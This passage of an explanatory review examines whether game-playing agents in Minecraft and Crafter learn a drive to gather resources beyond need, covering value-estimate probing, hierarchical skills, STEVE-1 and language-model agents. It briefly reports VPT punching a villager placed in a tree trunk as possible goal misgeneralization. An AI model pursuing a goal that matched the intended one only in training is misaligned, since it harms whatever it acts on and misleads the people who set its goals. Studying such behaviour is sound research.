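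Practice in the simulation helped most with the hardest items and also got the agent to each milestone sooner. But Dreamer 4 did not have to discover that getting a diamond starts with gathering wood. During the test games, it followed a fixed sequence of prompts that specified each task up to the diamond. It had already seen recordings of people doing each task, and every task had its own reward. Its results show how well an agent can learn to gather from examples, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it could discover for itself that gathering is useful.

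### Agents that start from nothing

DreamerV3 had no recordings or prompts. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained in Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. None of the algorithms they compared it with found any, though several got as far as an iron pickaxe under the same milestone rewards. Unlike the VPT agent that started from scratch, DreamerV3 did not have to hold a key down by chance for 60 steps to get its first log, because its designers made blocks easier to break.

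DreamerV3's model of the game probably mattered too. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that the agent's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on learning to predict reward. Such an agent can learn what happens when it hits a tree before it learns that wood leads to reward, though the milestones still determine which outcomes its policy pursues.

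Agents have also improved quickly in the Crafter family. The agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reached 69.66 per cent of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic after a million steps, while DreamerV3 reached 53.2 per cent in the same number of steps. The PPO agent of Matthews and colleagues needed a billion steps to reach about 90 per cent.

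Agents took longer to do well on the full Craftax. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (November 2025) reported that the best agent averaged 18 per cent of the maximum return. Ten months later, Cornelisse reported an agent with a return of 162, or 71 per cent of the maximum. She trained it from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps, using a fairly small network with memory. The agent makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the fire realm on level 6, well past the four levels that *CODE-SHARP* had described as the limit.

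Cornelisse also measured how many achievements an agent can unlock by chance. Over 1,000 episodes, an untrained network unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. It placed a stone in about 1 per cent of episodes and entered the Dungeon in 0.4 per cent. It never unlocked the other 53, so the agent could reach them only after its policy had changed. Because each achievement has its own reward, learning an easy one can make a harder one reachable, and the agent never has to connect collecting its first log directly to a fight six floors down.

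Cornelisse uses armour as an example of long-term planning, because a player who stays on the top floor to gather materials for it is more exposed to monsters there but will be safer in the dungeon later. An agent that accepts that risk might be gathering for protection, or for the achievement, since Craftax rewards making armour. A full suit has four pieces, but only the first iron piece unlocks the iron armour achievement. If the agent regularly goes back for enough iron to make the other three, the achievement can't be the reason.

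## What a trained Crafter agent's value estimates say about held resources

Value estimates give some indication of how an agent's network treats the things it has gathered, because a researcher can read the estimate for any state, including states that never occurred in play. In a Crafter agent that three researchers at the University of California, Davis, tested in October 2026, the estimate usually falls as the inventory fills. It should rise if training had taught the agent that possessions are good in themselves.

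### Changing one part of a state

For *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen trained a PPO agent in Craftax-Classic with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. They trained it for 100 billion steps but tested the network saved after 10 billion, when gains had begun to slow. By then the agent unlocked 20 of the 22 achievements in more than 90 per cent of episodes, the exceptions being eating a plant and collecting a diamond. The researchers froze the network and recorded 10,000 new episodes, from which they drew their test states.

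In each test, they changed one part of a recorded state, left the rest alone and compared the value estimates for the different versions. Craftax-Classic makes this easy because their agent receives a list of symbols instead of a picture, so they could delete a pickaxe without disturbing anything else. They used the game's rules to decide which version ought to have the higher estimate. The success rate is then

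success rate = K / N

where N is the number of states tested and K is the number in which the estimates came out in the expected order. A tiny difference in the right direction counts as much as a large one.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) had already recommended this kind of test for game-playing agents. It found that many researchers inferred what an agent represents from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It proposed checking such claims by altering the game.

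| Test | Expected order | States tested | Success rate | Rate for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A late-game inventory lowers the estimate in both early and late surroundings | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
| Diamond | Diamond with an iron pickaxe ranks above the other three combinations | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron with a stone pickaxe ranks above the other three combinations | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
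| Plant | A ripe plant ranks above an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |

### Why a full inventory lowers the estimate

Naderi and colleagues first plotted the value estimate over a whole episode. It started high and dropped quickly as the agent unlocked achievements. By step 300 the agent had nearly all of them except the diamond, and the estimate stayed close to zero until the agent found one at step 610. Discounting explains much of this low estimate. With γ at 0.99, even a diamond the agent is certain to collect 310 steps later is worth only 0.04.

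The fall itself is harder to explain, because the agent has no memory and so can't count the rewards it has received. Its observations don't record which achievements it has unlocked, either. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, list the 1,345 numbers that make up an observation in Craftax-Classic: 1,323 for the nearby map, 12 for the inventory, and ten for health, food, drink, energy, the direction the agent faces, the light level and whether it is asleep.

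The inventory is therefore the best available evidence of which one-time rewards the agent has already received. Tools are especially informative because they never wear out in Crafter. An agent holding a stone pickaxe must already have received the rewards for the pickaxe and its four prerequisites.

To test whether the network uses this evidence, they took one state from a fifth of the way through each episode and another from four fifths of the way through, and swapped the two inventories. In 8,906 of the 10,000 pairs, the estimate was lower with the late inventory than with the early one in both surroundings. In another 100 pairs the two inventories were identical, so swapping them could not change the estimate.

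The network can account for a tool's usefulness and still give a lower estimate once the agent has it, because the agent has already collected the reward for making it. Suppose an agent without a pickaxe will make one in 5 steps and mine its first stone 10 steps after that. With γ at 0.99, those two rewards are worth 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁵, or about 1.81. An agent that already has the pickaxe and is 10 steps from the same stone can expect only 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Having the pickaxe makes the stone worth 0.04 more, because it comes sooner, but an accurate estimate still falls by half without the reward for making the pickaxe.

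The swap also shows, though, that the network relies on a shortcut. It gives early states with late inventories lower estimates, even though an agent that actually started an episode with a full set of tools would be better off, since it could go straight to the stone, coal and iron and collect the rewards for them. The estimates are lower because the network cannot distinguish tools the agent was given from tools it made earlier in the episode.

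This is fairly good evidence that the network does not value possessions for their own sake, at least in its value estimates, because a network that did would have raised its estimate after the swap. But the swap changed all 12 inventory entries together, so the tools could account for the whole drop, while spare logs made no difference or even raised the estimate slightly. The paper also shows an example in which the estimate generally falls as the agent receives wood, a wooden pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn. Neither test compares two agents with the same tools, one holding two logs and the other nine, which would bear most directly on surplus.

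Some of the drop may also come from how this agent's episodes end. A value estimate predicts reward under the agent's own policy, and 69 per cent of the recorded episodes ended when the agent entered lava.

### Diamonds, iron and the right pickaxe

The other tests check whether the network connects a material with the tool it requires. For diamonds, Naderi and colleagues took states from just before the agent first collected one and made four versions of each, covering every combination of having or lacking the diamond and the iron pickaxe. The version with both had the highest value estimate in 3,330 of 3,483 states. They left out 21 states in which the agent carried the materials for another iron pickaxe, because the estimate might then have included a reward for making it.

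This result alone does not show that the network has learned that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. A network that added one fixed bonus for a visible diamond and another for an iron pickaxe would also rank the version with both highest. Even a network that simply gave higher values to states with tools would pass this test.

The inventory result makes that explanation unlikely. The agent makes an iron pickaxe in almost every episode, so most late inventories probably include one, yet these inventories usually lower the estimate. The pickaxe seems to raise the estimate only when there is a diamond to use it on. A more direct check would measure how much the pickaxe adds when the diamond is present and subtract how much it adds when the diamond is absent. The success rate doesn't measure this difference, because it ignores the order of the three lower estimates.

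The success rate for iron was lower, at 87.7 per cent, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The iron test left out 3,281 states, about a third of the total, because in those states the agent could have made another stone pickaxe. Both tests replaced the missing ore with ordinary stone, so the agent still had something to mine in the versions without ore.

The method failed for stone. With stone in view, the value estimate was typically lower when the agent had a wooden pickaxe than when it had none, although it needs the pickaxe to mine the stone. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory affecting the estimate more than such a common material does. The worked example above suggests that this order may even be correct, because an agent without a pickaxe appears to have two rewards ahead of it instead of one. A test that expects the opposite order can't show whether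 the network has learned what the pickaxe is for. The same problem would arise with wood, because trees are common too, and the study gives no success rate for wood alone.

The tests support a narrower claim than Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that the value network contains an implicit model of the world. In the diamond test, the agent was already facing the diamond, one action away from the reward, so the network only had to recognise a combination that had often come just before reward in training. It didn't have to infer that iron in the inventory could be used to make a pickaxe for mining a diamond out of sight. When the researchers repeated the tests on earlier versions of the network, the success rates rose as the agent became better at collecting each material, as we would expect if the network learned each combination from the agent's successes.

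All these results come from one training run with one random seed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the inventory result, from 88.5 to 89.7 per cent, covers variation between episodes but not between agents. Another agent trained the same way might have learned to rely on different clues.

### From the estimate to the action

A PPO agent uses its value estimates to update its policy during training, not to choose actions during play. So the policy could keep chopping trees even if the network gave a low value to a state with nine logs. The estimates also predict only Crafter's reward. If an experimenter wanted the agent to walk to a lake and ignore everything else, the estimates would still predict the reward from things like making pickaxes and collecting diamonds.

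An agent's policy and value function can learn quite different things. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on simple video games. Some agents used one network for both policy and value, and others used a separate network for each. The separate value network held about four times as much information linking one moment to the next as the shared network did, while the separate policy network held almost none. A value network might therefore learn a good deal about how the game unfolds without the policy representing any of it. The value network still affected what the policy learned by influencing which parts of the game the agent explored during training.

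Language models show a similar gap. In *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), three models navigated small grids in which they could see only the neighbouring cells. In 34 to 58 per cent of all states, a linear readout of the model's internal activity identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. The researchers had trained the readout on the correct answers, so it may have picked up information that the model never used to evaluate its moves. Pushing the activity along the readout's direction had little consistent effect on what the models did, which is a good reason not to treat a readable value as a cause of behaviour.

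In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) studied a part of a Crafter agent that feeds both its policy and its value estimate. They trained a PPO agent for a million steps, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the agent's next achievement from this part's activity. The classifier picked the correct one of 22 achievements 44.9 per cent of the time, but the median probability it gave to the correct one was 0.24. When they also trained the network to anticipate the next achievement, accuracy rose to 73.6 per cent and the agent reached difficult achievements more often. The ordinary agent therefore had some information about its next achievement, but less than it could have used. This information may not be a plan, since an agent with wood and no table will often place a table next whether or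 not it represents one as a goal.

An agent with memory might also value held resources differently. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents with memory in ForageWorld, a foraging game built on Craftax. The agents explored, then returned to food patches they had found. The researchers could decode an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from its internal state, but only if they had also trained it to predict its position. An agent with memory could in principle keep track of the achievements it had unlocked, and its value estimates might then depend less on the inventory. The drop that Naderi and colleagues measured may partly reflect their agent's lack of any other record of its achievements.

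### A villager under the leaves

VPT, the Minecraft agent that learned first from videos and then from item rewards, provides more direct evidence about policies. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues studied what makes it chop trees in *Interpretability in Action* (2024). It normally starts by going to the nearest tree and taking four logs. Saliency maps suggested that from a distance it attended more to the leaves than to the trunk.

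In the next test, VPT faced a tree with a villager in brown clothes in place of the trunk, held there by invisible blocks. Killing the villager takes about 20 punches, and VPT did so in roughly 30 per cent of episodes. In one of these, it then opened its inventory, which was empty, as it usually does after chopping. When villagers were free to move, they ran off after the first blows and the agent stopped chasing them.

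Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It could also be a perception error by an agent trying to collect wood. VPT seems to have been less confident about the villager than about real trees. When the researchers blocked every attack to which it gave a probability below 99 per cent, it left the villager alone but still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe. Either way, the episode shows what triggers the chopping but is little evidence of whether the agent would collect wood it didn't need.

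They also altered the network directly, by recording its activity in front of a tree and in an empty field, then adding three times the difference while VPT played. VPT then kept punching at the air with no tree nearby. When they subtracted the same amount, VPT failed to punch a tree in front of it. In both cases the sight of a tree, or its internal equivalent, seems to control the chopping quite directly, as it would in a task routine. But the added activity also left VPT unable to do things it could do before, so it may have disrupted much more than the agent's response to trees.

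Another of their experiments comes closer to a test for surplus. They started VPT with enough logs for a crafting table. In most episodes it used those logs and carried on, so its gathering evidently depends on what it already holds, at least most of the time. On the first try it dropped the logs and went to find a tree, which would suggest a rigid routine if it were typical, but they needed more than 500 further episodes to see it happen again.

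Jucys and colleagues warn that these are anecdotes about a single trained network, and compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". VPT also needed wood in all of these episodes because it was always trying to make a diamond pickaxe. It has no input that lets an experimenter set a different goal.

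## Gathering skills shared across goals in goal-conditioned and hierarchical agents

Unlike VPT, many agents accept different goals and use the same gathering skill for many of them. Designers often split such an agent into a high-level selector, which chooses a subgoal such as collecting wood, and a low-level part, which works on the subgoal until a stopping condition holds. The selector then chooses again. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of this hierarchical approach, defines each reusable skill by a policy, a rule for when the skill can start and a rule for when it ends. A wood skill can start anywhere, because cutting a tree takes no tool, and it might end as soon as the agent has one more log.

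A hierarchical agent may collect wood for dozens of goals without having a drive to gather it. Whether it has such a drive depends on when its selector calls the wood skill.

### From a stone pickaxe back to a tree

In *CODE-SHARP*, a language model writes a short program for each skill during training, and these programs determine which skill the agent uses during play. The program for a stone pickaxe checks, in order, whether the agent has wood, has stone, and is near a table. If a condition fails, the system moves to a skill paired with that condition that can satisfy it, then checks that skill's conditions, and so on until it reaches a skill that can start right away. It repeats this process at every step of the game.

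Suppose the agent starts with nothing, each wooden item uses up one log, and trees and stone are close to the table. The system then works through the goal like this:

| What the agent has | What is missing for a stone pickaxe | Skill that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wood | Collect wood |
| One log | Stone, which needs a wooden pickaxe, which needs a table | Place table |
| A table | Wood | Collect wood |
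| A table and one log | Stone, which needs a wooden pickaxe | Make wooden pickaxe |
| A table and a wooden pickaxe | Wood | Collect wood |
| The same and one log | Stone | Mine stone |
| The same and one stone | Nothing | Make stone pickaxe |

The wood skill runs three times, once for each item that uses wood, and never while the agent still has a log. Only the programs plan this gathering and connect wood with its uses. The neural network receives the game state and the name of the running skill, but not the final goal, so its inputs don't show whether a log is for a table or a sword.

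The selector can also send the agent for wood it could do without. If the stone is far from the table, the third condition fails once the agent has mined the stone, and the program has the agent build a new table instead of walking back to the old one. The new table uses up the log, so the agent has to chop another. The agent makes this extra trip because of how the language model wrote the rule, whether or not the network's training favoured wood.

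In Craftax-Classic, agents trained this way had six times the median performance of earlier methods that also invent their own goals, and only they reliably made iron tools and mined diamonds. A longer run in an extended version of Craftax produced about 90 skills. On four sets of long tasks it had not practised, the agent matched or beat agents trained on the true rewards. These results are good evidence that a system can reuse gathering skills. However, the language model had the game's source code, which contains the recipes, so the results are weak evidence that a system can discover what those skills are for.

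### Older ways to share a skill

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) used one wood-gathering skill for several goals in a two-dimensional crafting game. The agent received a short list of named steps for each task but was not told what the names meant. The lists for making planks and making sticks both began with "get wood". Each name had its own small network, which the agent used in every task whose list included that name. At each moment, the network chose either an ordinary action or a stop action, which passed control to the next step.

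The agent received a reward only for finishing a task, so it learned to get wood without being rewarded for the wood itself. Crafter and DreamerV3's Minecraft task can't show this, because both reward collecting wood. The lists of steps helped the agent a lot, since they revealed that planks and sticks start with the same step. Andreas and colleagues also kept a separate value estimate for each task, because the same skill leads to different rewards in different tasks.

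Sharing skills helped the agent complete 89 per cent of its training tasks, compared with 49 per cent for a single network given the same lists and 44 per cent for a separate network per task. Andreas and colleagues also held back two four-step tasks from training. When given the lists for these, the agent completed them 77 per cent of the time without further training, while the single network managed 1 per cent. When the agent instead had to learn by trial and error which skills to call, it completed them 76 per cent of the time.

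More recent work tries to avoid using the lists. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) looks for shared skills in recordings of expert play in a simplified Craftax. One set of recordings covers six kinds of goals built from five skills, which include collecting wood and making a wooden pickaxe.

*Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Plan4MC, a Minecraft agent that uses a graph of skills instead of fixed lists. The researchers used ChatGPT to list what each of 55 skills uses up, requires and produces, then corrected six mistakes. Making a stone pickaxe, for example, uses up three cobblestones and two sticks and requires a nearby crafting table. The agent plans by searching backwards from its goal and subtracting whatever it already carries, and its search for sticks often leads back to a tree.

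In the stone pickaxe test, the agent started with a wooden pickaxe. Its first plan had 16 steps and used nine different skills. It succeeded in only 17 per cent of 30 games, partly because its skills were unreliable. Chopping a log worked 56 per cent of the time in training but only 33 per cent in the tests. The agent could recover from a failed skill because it checked its inventory and planned again after each skill. Across ten tasks that involved mining stone, it succeeded 29 per cent of the time, but never when it had to stick to its first plan.

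Plan4MC also shares a search skill across goals. Whether the agent needs a tree or a cow, the same policy covers as much ground as possible and stops when the target comes into range. Without this skill, the average success rate on ten tasks that begin with cutting trees fell from 42 to 19 per cent.

### Agents without a separate selector

Moon and colleagues train a Crafter agent that has no selector and receives no goal, but learns to predict which achievement it will unlock next. They add two kinds of training to PPO. The first makes the network represent a state and action more like the next achievement in the episode and less like other moments. The second matches achievements between episodes, so that the network represents collecting wood similarly in different worlds. The agent also receives its most recent achievement as memory. Together these changes raised its Crafter score from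 15.6 to 21.8 per cent after a million steps, and the first contributed more than half of the gain.

This agent can evidently gather resources in a useful order without an explicit planner. But training links each moment to whatever the agent achieved next, even if the earlier step wasn't needed for it. If the agent often picks up a sapling after collecting wood, the network learns to expect the sapling, although getting one doesn't require wood. The method may strengthen such habits as much as any knowledge of what wood is for.

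A goal-conditioned network can also work without a selector. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) trained one on hundreds of goals in Craftax, many as simple as having a cow directly to the left. After a billion steps, the network reached the cow goals 99 per cent of the time but essentially never reached goals involving frost trolls, which live much deeper in the game. A cow would work nearly as well as the lake for testing a gathering drive, because the agent needs no wood to stand next to one, but the success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent chopped trees on the way.

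### What STEVE-1 collects when asked for something else

*STEVE-1* comes closer to providing that evidence. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) adapted VPT to follow short instructions such as "get dirt" or "chop a tree". They picked moments 15 to 200 steps apart in recordings of play and treated the steps before each moment as an attempt to achieve what happened there. If a player was digging at one of these moments, the steps before it became an example of how to get dirt.

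This labelling could teach an agent to gather things it doesn't need. A player who chops a log on the way to some dirt produces an example in which chopping appears to be part of getting dirt. *CrafterDojo* reports a similar problem in adapting the method to Crafter, where a player can place a table, make a pickaxe and make a sword in three consecutive steps. Random cuts lumped all three under one goal, so the paper divides the recordings into segments first.

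Lifshitz and colleagues counted what STEVE-1 held in games lasting two and a half minutes. These are the average amounts of dirt:

| Instruction | Dirt collected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Break a flower | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| Collect seeds | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Dig as far as possible | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| Get dirt | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| A longer request that asks for dirt in several ways | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

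STEVE-1 collected some dirt even when instructed to collect seeds. Lifshitz and colleagues report that it collected 75 times as much dirt as VPT when asked for dirt, which puts VPT's average below 0.4. The instruction to collect seeds therefore seems to have increased the amount of dirt collected, probably because the agent aimed at grass and accidentally hit the ground beneath it.

Wood is more interesting because VPT chops trees without any instruction. STEVE-1 collected 4.9 times as much wood as VPT when asked to chop a tree. Lifshitz and colleagues report that it collected less wood than VPT when given unrelated instructions, such as breaking a flower. This suggests that STEVE-1 has no general drive to gather wood, since such a drive should have kept the count up whatever the instruction.

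However, part of this drop comes from how the researchers choose actions during play. The network scores each action twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and the system combines the scores:

final score = (1 + λ) × score with instruction − λ × score without instruction

Suppose an agent told to get dirt is facing a tree. Chopping scores 2 without the instruction and 1 with it, while digging scores 0 without it and 1 with it. If λ is 0, the agent is equally likely to chop or dig. If λ is 6, the value used for text instructions, chopping gets 7 × 1 − 6 × 2 = −5 and digging gets 7 × 1 − 6 × 0 = 7, so digging is about 160,000 times as likely. The formula therefore suppresses whatever VPT does by default, including chopping. Lifshitz and colleagues introduced it because the agent otherwise often ignored its instruction. A fairer test for a drive to gather would count the logs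 the agent collects under unrelated instructions with λ at 0.

The old habit may also have survived in one case where the goal was similar. In videos the researchers reviewed of the agent pursuing goals shown as short clips, it broke wood more often than leaves when the goal was leaves. Jucys and colleagues later found that leaves seem to attract VPT to trees, so the agent could instead have confused two parts of a tree. It made similar mistakes with animals. After a clip of someone punching a cow, it might punch whichever animal was nearest.

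STEVE-1 can gather well but rarely gathers for a later purpose. When the researchers showed it a tower or wooden planks as the goal, it almost always failed. When they acted as the selector, first setting the goal of gathering dirt or logs and then switching to the final goal halfway through the game, it built a tower in 50 per cent of games and made planks in 70 per cent.

### New goals, recoloured trees and scarce resources

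Lifshitz and colleagues also tested whether the agent could follow instructions it hadn't been trained on. They removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" from the data that links text to goals, and the agent still dug holes and collected dirt when asked. But the rest of the system had been trained on plenty of digging, so only the connection between the words and the behaviour was new.

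*GROW* (2026) provides a broader test. It uses reinforcement learning to improve a Minecraft agent built on a vision-language model, and measures success on tasks included in that training and on tasks left out of it:

| Kind of task | Included in training: before and after | Left out: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied | 35.0% → 90.0% | 41.9% → 59.2% |
| Using game menus | 10.0% → 92.5% | 21.3% → 68.2% |
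| Combat | 45.0% → 85.0% | 19.8% → 47.5% |

The agent improved at everything, including tasks it hadn't practised, so it must have learned something reusable. On embodied tasks, the group most likely to include gathering, it gained 55 points on the tasks it practised but only 17 on the others, so much of what it learned there was probably specific to the practised tasks.

In *Attacca* (2026), a Minecraft agent receives a picture of a target, taken in a different world. It has to find a similar target and mine it, hunt it or place blocks at it. An episode counts as a clean success only if the agent reaches the goal without interacting with any object of the wrong kind, so an agent that mined something else on the way would fail even if it passed an ordinary test.

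*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CrafterOOD, a set of altered Crafter worlds for testing whether agents can use familiar skills in unfamiliar settings. Some worlds change the colours of trees, cows, stones and other objects, while others change the number of resources and enemies. The table compares an ordinary PPO agent with one whose network processes the picture as separate patches, roughly one per object. Each pair of numbers gives the Crafter score in the training world and then in the test world.

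| Change between training and testing | Ordinary PPO agent | Object-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three new colours, never seen in training | 10.5 → 7.3 | 11.1 → 8.0 |
| The same colours, each on 4% of objects in training | 10.1 → 9.1 | 10.5 → 9.4 |
| From four times the resources and few enemies to ordinary Crafter | 13.1 → 8.8 | 18.6 → 12.8 |
| From the same easy world to one with about a quarter of the usual resources and four times the enemies | 14.6 → 3.0 | 17.8 → 4.9 |

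New colours lowered both agents' scores but didn't entirely stop them from gathering. An agent that never collected wood would score less than 5.5, even if in every episode it unlocked all eight achievements that don't need wood. Both agents scored well above that, so they must sometimes have collected wood from trees in colours they had never seen. Stanić and colleagues suggest that chance played a large part. Even a little variety in training made the drop in score much smaller.

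Scores drop from the easy world to ordinary Crafter partly because ordinary Crafter is harder. Standard PPO agents trained in ordinary Crafter scored about 10.3 there, around 1.5 points more than those trained in the easy world. The object-based agent scored about 11 in ordinary Crafter after training there, and did better after training in the easy world. We can't make the same comparison for the harshest world, since none of the agents trained in it. That world also changed the number of enemies along with the resources, so the score of 3.0 may reflect early deaths as much as poor gathering.

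Stanić and colleagues also trained agents without the inventory display, which includes food and water levels. The ordinary agent's score fell from 10.3 to 6.9. The score of agents with memory fell less, from 10.4 to 7.7. These agents therefore seem to use their inventory to decide what to do next, even without a separate selector.

### When a shared skill would become a drive

All these agents reuse behaviour to some extent, but a reusable wood skill does not by itself show a drive to gather. It becomes part of such a drive if the selector calls it for goals that neither need wood nor justify keeping a reserve. In a system with an explicit selector, an experimenter could check for this by repeating the lake test and counting how often the selector calls the wood skill.

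For Plan4MC and *CODE-SHARP*, the count should be close to zero unless a rule is wrong, because their selectors follow written recipes and reinforcement learning changes only the low-level policy. That policy could still chop trees when it should be walking to the lake, so the experimenter would have to count logs collected as well as skill calls.

The way *CODE-SHARP* trains its agent might encourage extra gathering. When the agent completes one goal, it gets another in the same episode, and a spare log can save it time on the next one. If its training counts rewards from later goals, the policy could learn to chop any tree it passes, whichever skill is running. The extra wood would be useful during training, but unnecessary if the agent kept gathering it when no other goal followed.

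Some designs could hide such a tendency. Qi and colleagues' system uses a language model to decide which actions fit the current goal, and blocks most of the others for part of training. The blocking is strictest 40 per cent of the way through training and is gone for the last fifth, so a test at the end would still show what the policy does when no actions are blocked. Crafter also has a single action for chopping, drinking and fighting, so a block on chopping would stop the agent from drinking.

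A learned selector would be more informative than a written one, because training could give it a habit of calling the wood skill. In the trial-and-error test of Andreas and colleagues, the discount factor was 0.9, so a 20-step detour would have reduced the reward's value by 88 per cent, which gave the agent a strong reason to learn to avoid detours. But if nearly every training task starts with wood, calling the wood skill first is almost never a detour, and the selector has little chance to learn when to leave it out. The success rates that Andreas and colleagues report don't show whether the agent made unnecessary calls.

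## Language-model agents that plan their gathering

Language models helped write the recipes and skill programs that guide Plan4MC and *CODE-SHARP*. They can also plan directly during play. People have written many guides, wikis and forum posts about Minecraft, and a model trained on that text can usually list the materials for a stone pickaxe, which DreamerV3 had to learn from experience.

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. It starts from a goal, recalls what the goal requires, and works backwards to a list of raw materials. It subtracts what it already carries and decides what to collect first. Then it issues an action or writes a short program. The game runs this and returns text, such as the new inventory or an error message, and the model revises its list or program. Reward typically doesn't change the model's weights during play, so the agent has to keep what it learns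 in its notes, its saved programs or the text still in its context.

### From a portal back to three logs

The last enemy in Minecraft, the Ender Dragon, lives in a separate dimension called the End. To get there, a player has to fill the frame of an underground portal with up to twelve Eyes of Ender. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a run in which the players needed all twelve. Each eye takes one ender pearl and one blaze powder.

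For every item on the list, the planner works out how many times to use the recipe:

number of crafts = ⌈(amount needed − amount held) ÷ amount made per craft⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. A player who needs twelve planks and holds five is seven short, and since a log makes four planks, it has to cut two logs. Applying this repeatedly to the twelve eyes, for a player who starts with nothing, gives the following list:

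| Needed | What the game requires | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Eyes of Ender | One pearl and one blaze powder each | 12 pearls, 12 blaze powder |
| 12 blaze powder | One blaze rod makes two | 6 blaze rods, found only in the Nether |
| A portal to the Nether | Ten blocks of obsidian, and flint and steel to light them | Lava, water, a bucket, 1 flint, 1 iron ingot |
| A bucket | Three iron ingots | 3 iron ingots |
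| 4 iron ingots in all | Iron ore, a stone pickaxe, a furnace and fuel | 4 iron ore, 11 cobblestones |
| A table, two pickaxes and the fuel | Nine planks for crafting, three to burn | 3 logs |

Three logs are the bare minimum. The list has no food, weapons or armour in it and assumes that nothing gets lost, so a sensible player would cut more. But the row above each entry gives the reason for it, and the list also gives the agent a stopping point, because an agent following it doesn't need a fourth log until it adds an item that requires one.

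A plan depends on correct recipes. ChatGPT made mistakes in the recipes for Plan4MC, which people corrected, but an agent playing on its own has to find such mistakes by trying the recipes. Wu and colleagues set up a test of this kind in Crafter by giving language models a manual drawn from the text of Hafner's paper, which leaves out some quantities. They report that a table takes two pieces of wood and a furnace takes eight stones, which the models had to find out during play.

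In 2023, two versions of GPT-4 scored 0.26 and 0.32 of the human level, and no other model scored above 0.07. The set-up made learning from mistakes hard because the recommended setting showed the model only its last five steps. If it failed to build a table and then walked six steps to another tree, it could no longer see the failure.

### Where the goals came from

Four systems from 2023 established most of the planning loop that language-model agents use to gather resources in Minecraft. They differ in who chose the goal, which affects what we can learn from their gathering.

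DEPS ("Describe, Explain, Plan and Select") received its tasks from people. A language model broke each task into subgoals, and a separate trained controller carried them out. When a subgoal failed, the system described the situation in words, and the model explained the failure and wrote a new plan. If the agent could do two subgoals in either order, a selector picked the one that looked quicker from the agent's current position.

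Ghost in the Minecraft also worked on goals that its researchers set, mostly items to obtain. Its language model produced an explicit gathering list by splitting each item into a tree of smaller goals, each with a quantity and the materials and tool required. The model could look up written knowledge about the game.

In Voyager, GPT-4 set the curriculum by proposing each new task based on the agent's inventory and surroundings. It also wrote a program for each task, and programs that worked went into a library for later use. In a sense Voyager chose its own goals, but GPT-4 had been instructed to set tasks that would lead the agent to discover as many different things as possible, so a new kind of item counted as progress whether or not the agent ever used it. Voyager's broad collecting is therefore little evidence of whether a language model would gather without being asked.

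JARVIS-1 took instructions from people and also proposed practice tasks for itself. It stored successful plans in a memory, which it consulted when a similar task came up.

In all four systems, people or the model itself had stated why wood was needed before the agent went to gather it. But none of the systems had to go far beyond the materials of Minecraft's ordinary world. Faldor and colleagues note that the longest tasks reported in this line of work were ones like obtaining diamond tools.

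### Four players and one objective

In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much longer task. They put four agents into a newly generated Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. All were copies of a general-purpose coding agent running on the model Gemini 4 Argon. The one-paragraph objective allowed any means within the rules of survival mode and left the agents to decide how to share the work. Their other instructions were to check results, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. These instructions applied to any environment and did not cover what to gather.

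The agents acted through Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters from code, and never saw the screen. A typical program might make the character walk to certain coordinates and mine every iron ore within 16 blocks. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, long enough for more than 600 of the small actions that VPT chose one at a time. About 22 per cent of programs ended in an error, and the agent then read the error message and tried again.

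The agents could search the web, but they probably worked mainly from what the model already knew. There is no mention of a web source in their programs, their chat, or the report of a fifth agent that observed the game without playing.

They defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths:

| Time into the run | What happened | Supplies involved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One player proposed a division of labour | None yet |
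| 1 h 42 min | The team lit its portal to the Nether | Obsidian, flint, buckets |
| About 5 h 30 min | The team had 15 ender pearls in a shared chest | Pearls |
| 10 h 46 min | One player calculated where the End portal was | Two thrown Eyes of Ender |
| 13 h 17 min | The team lit the End portal | Twelve Eyes of Ender |
| About 21 h | One player worked out why the dragon kept healing | Dirt |
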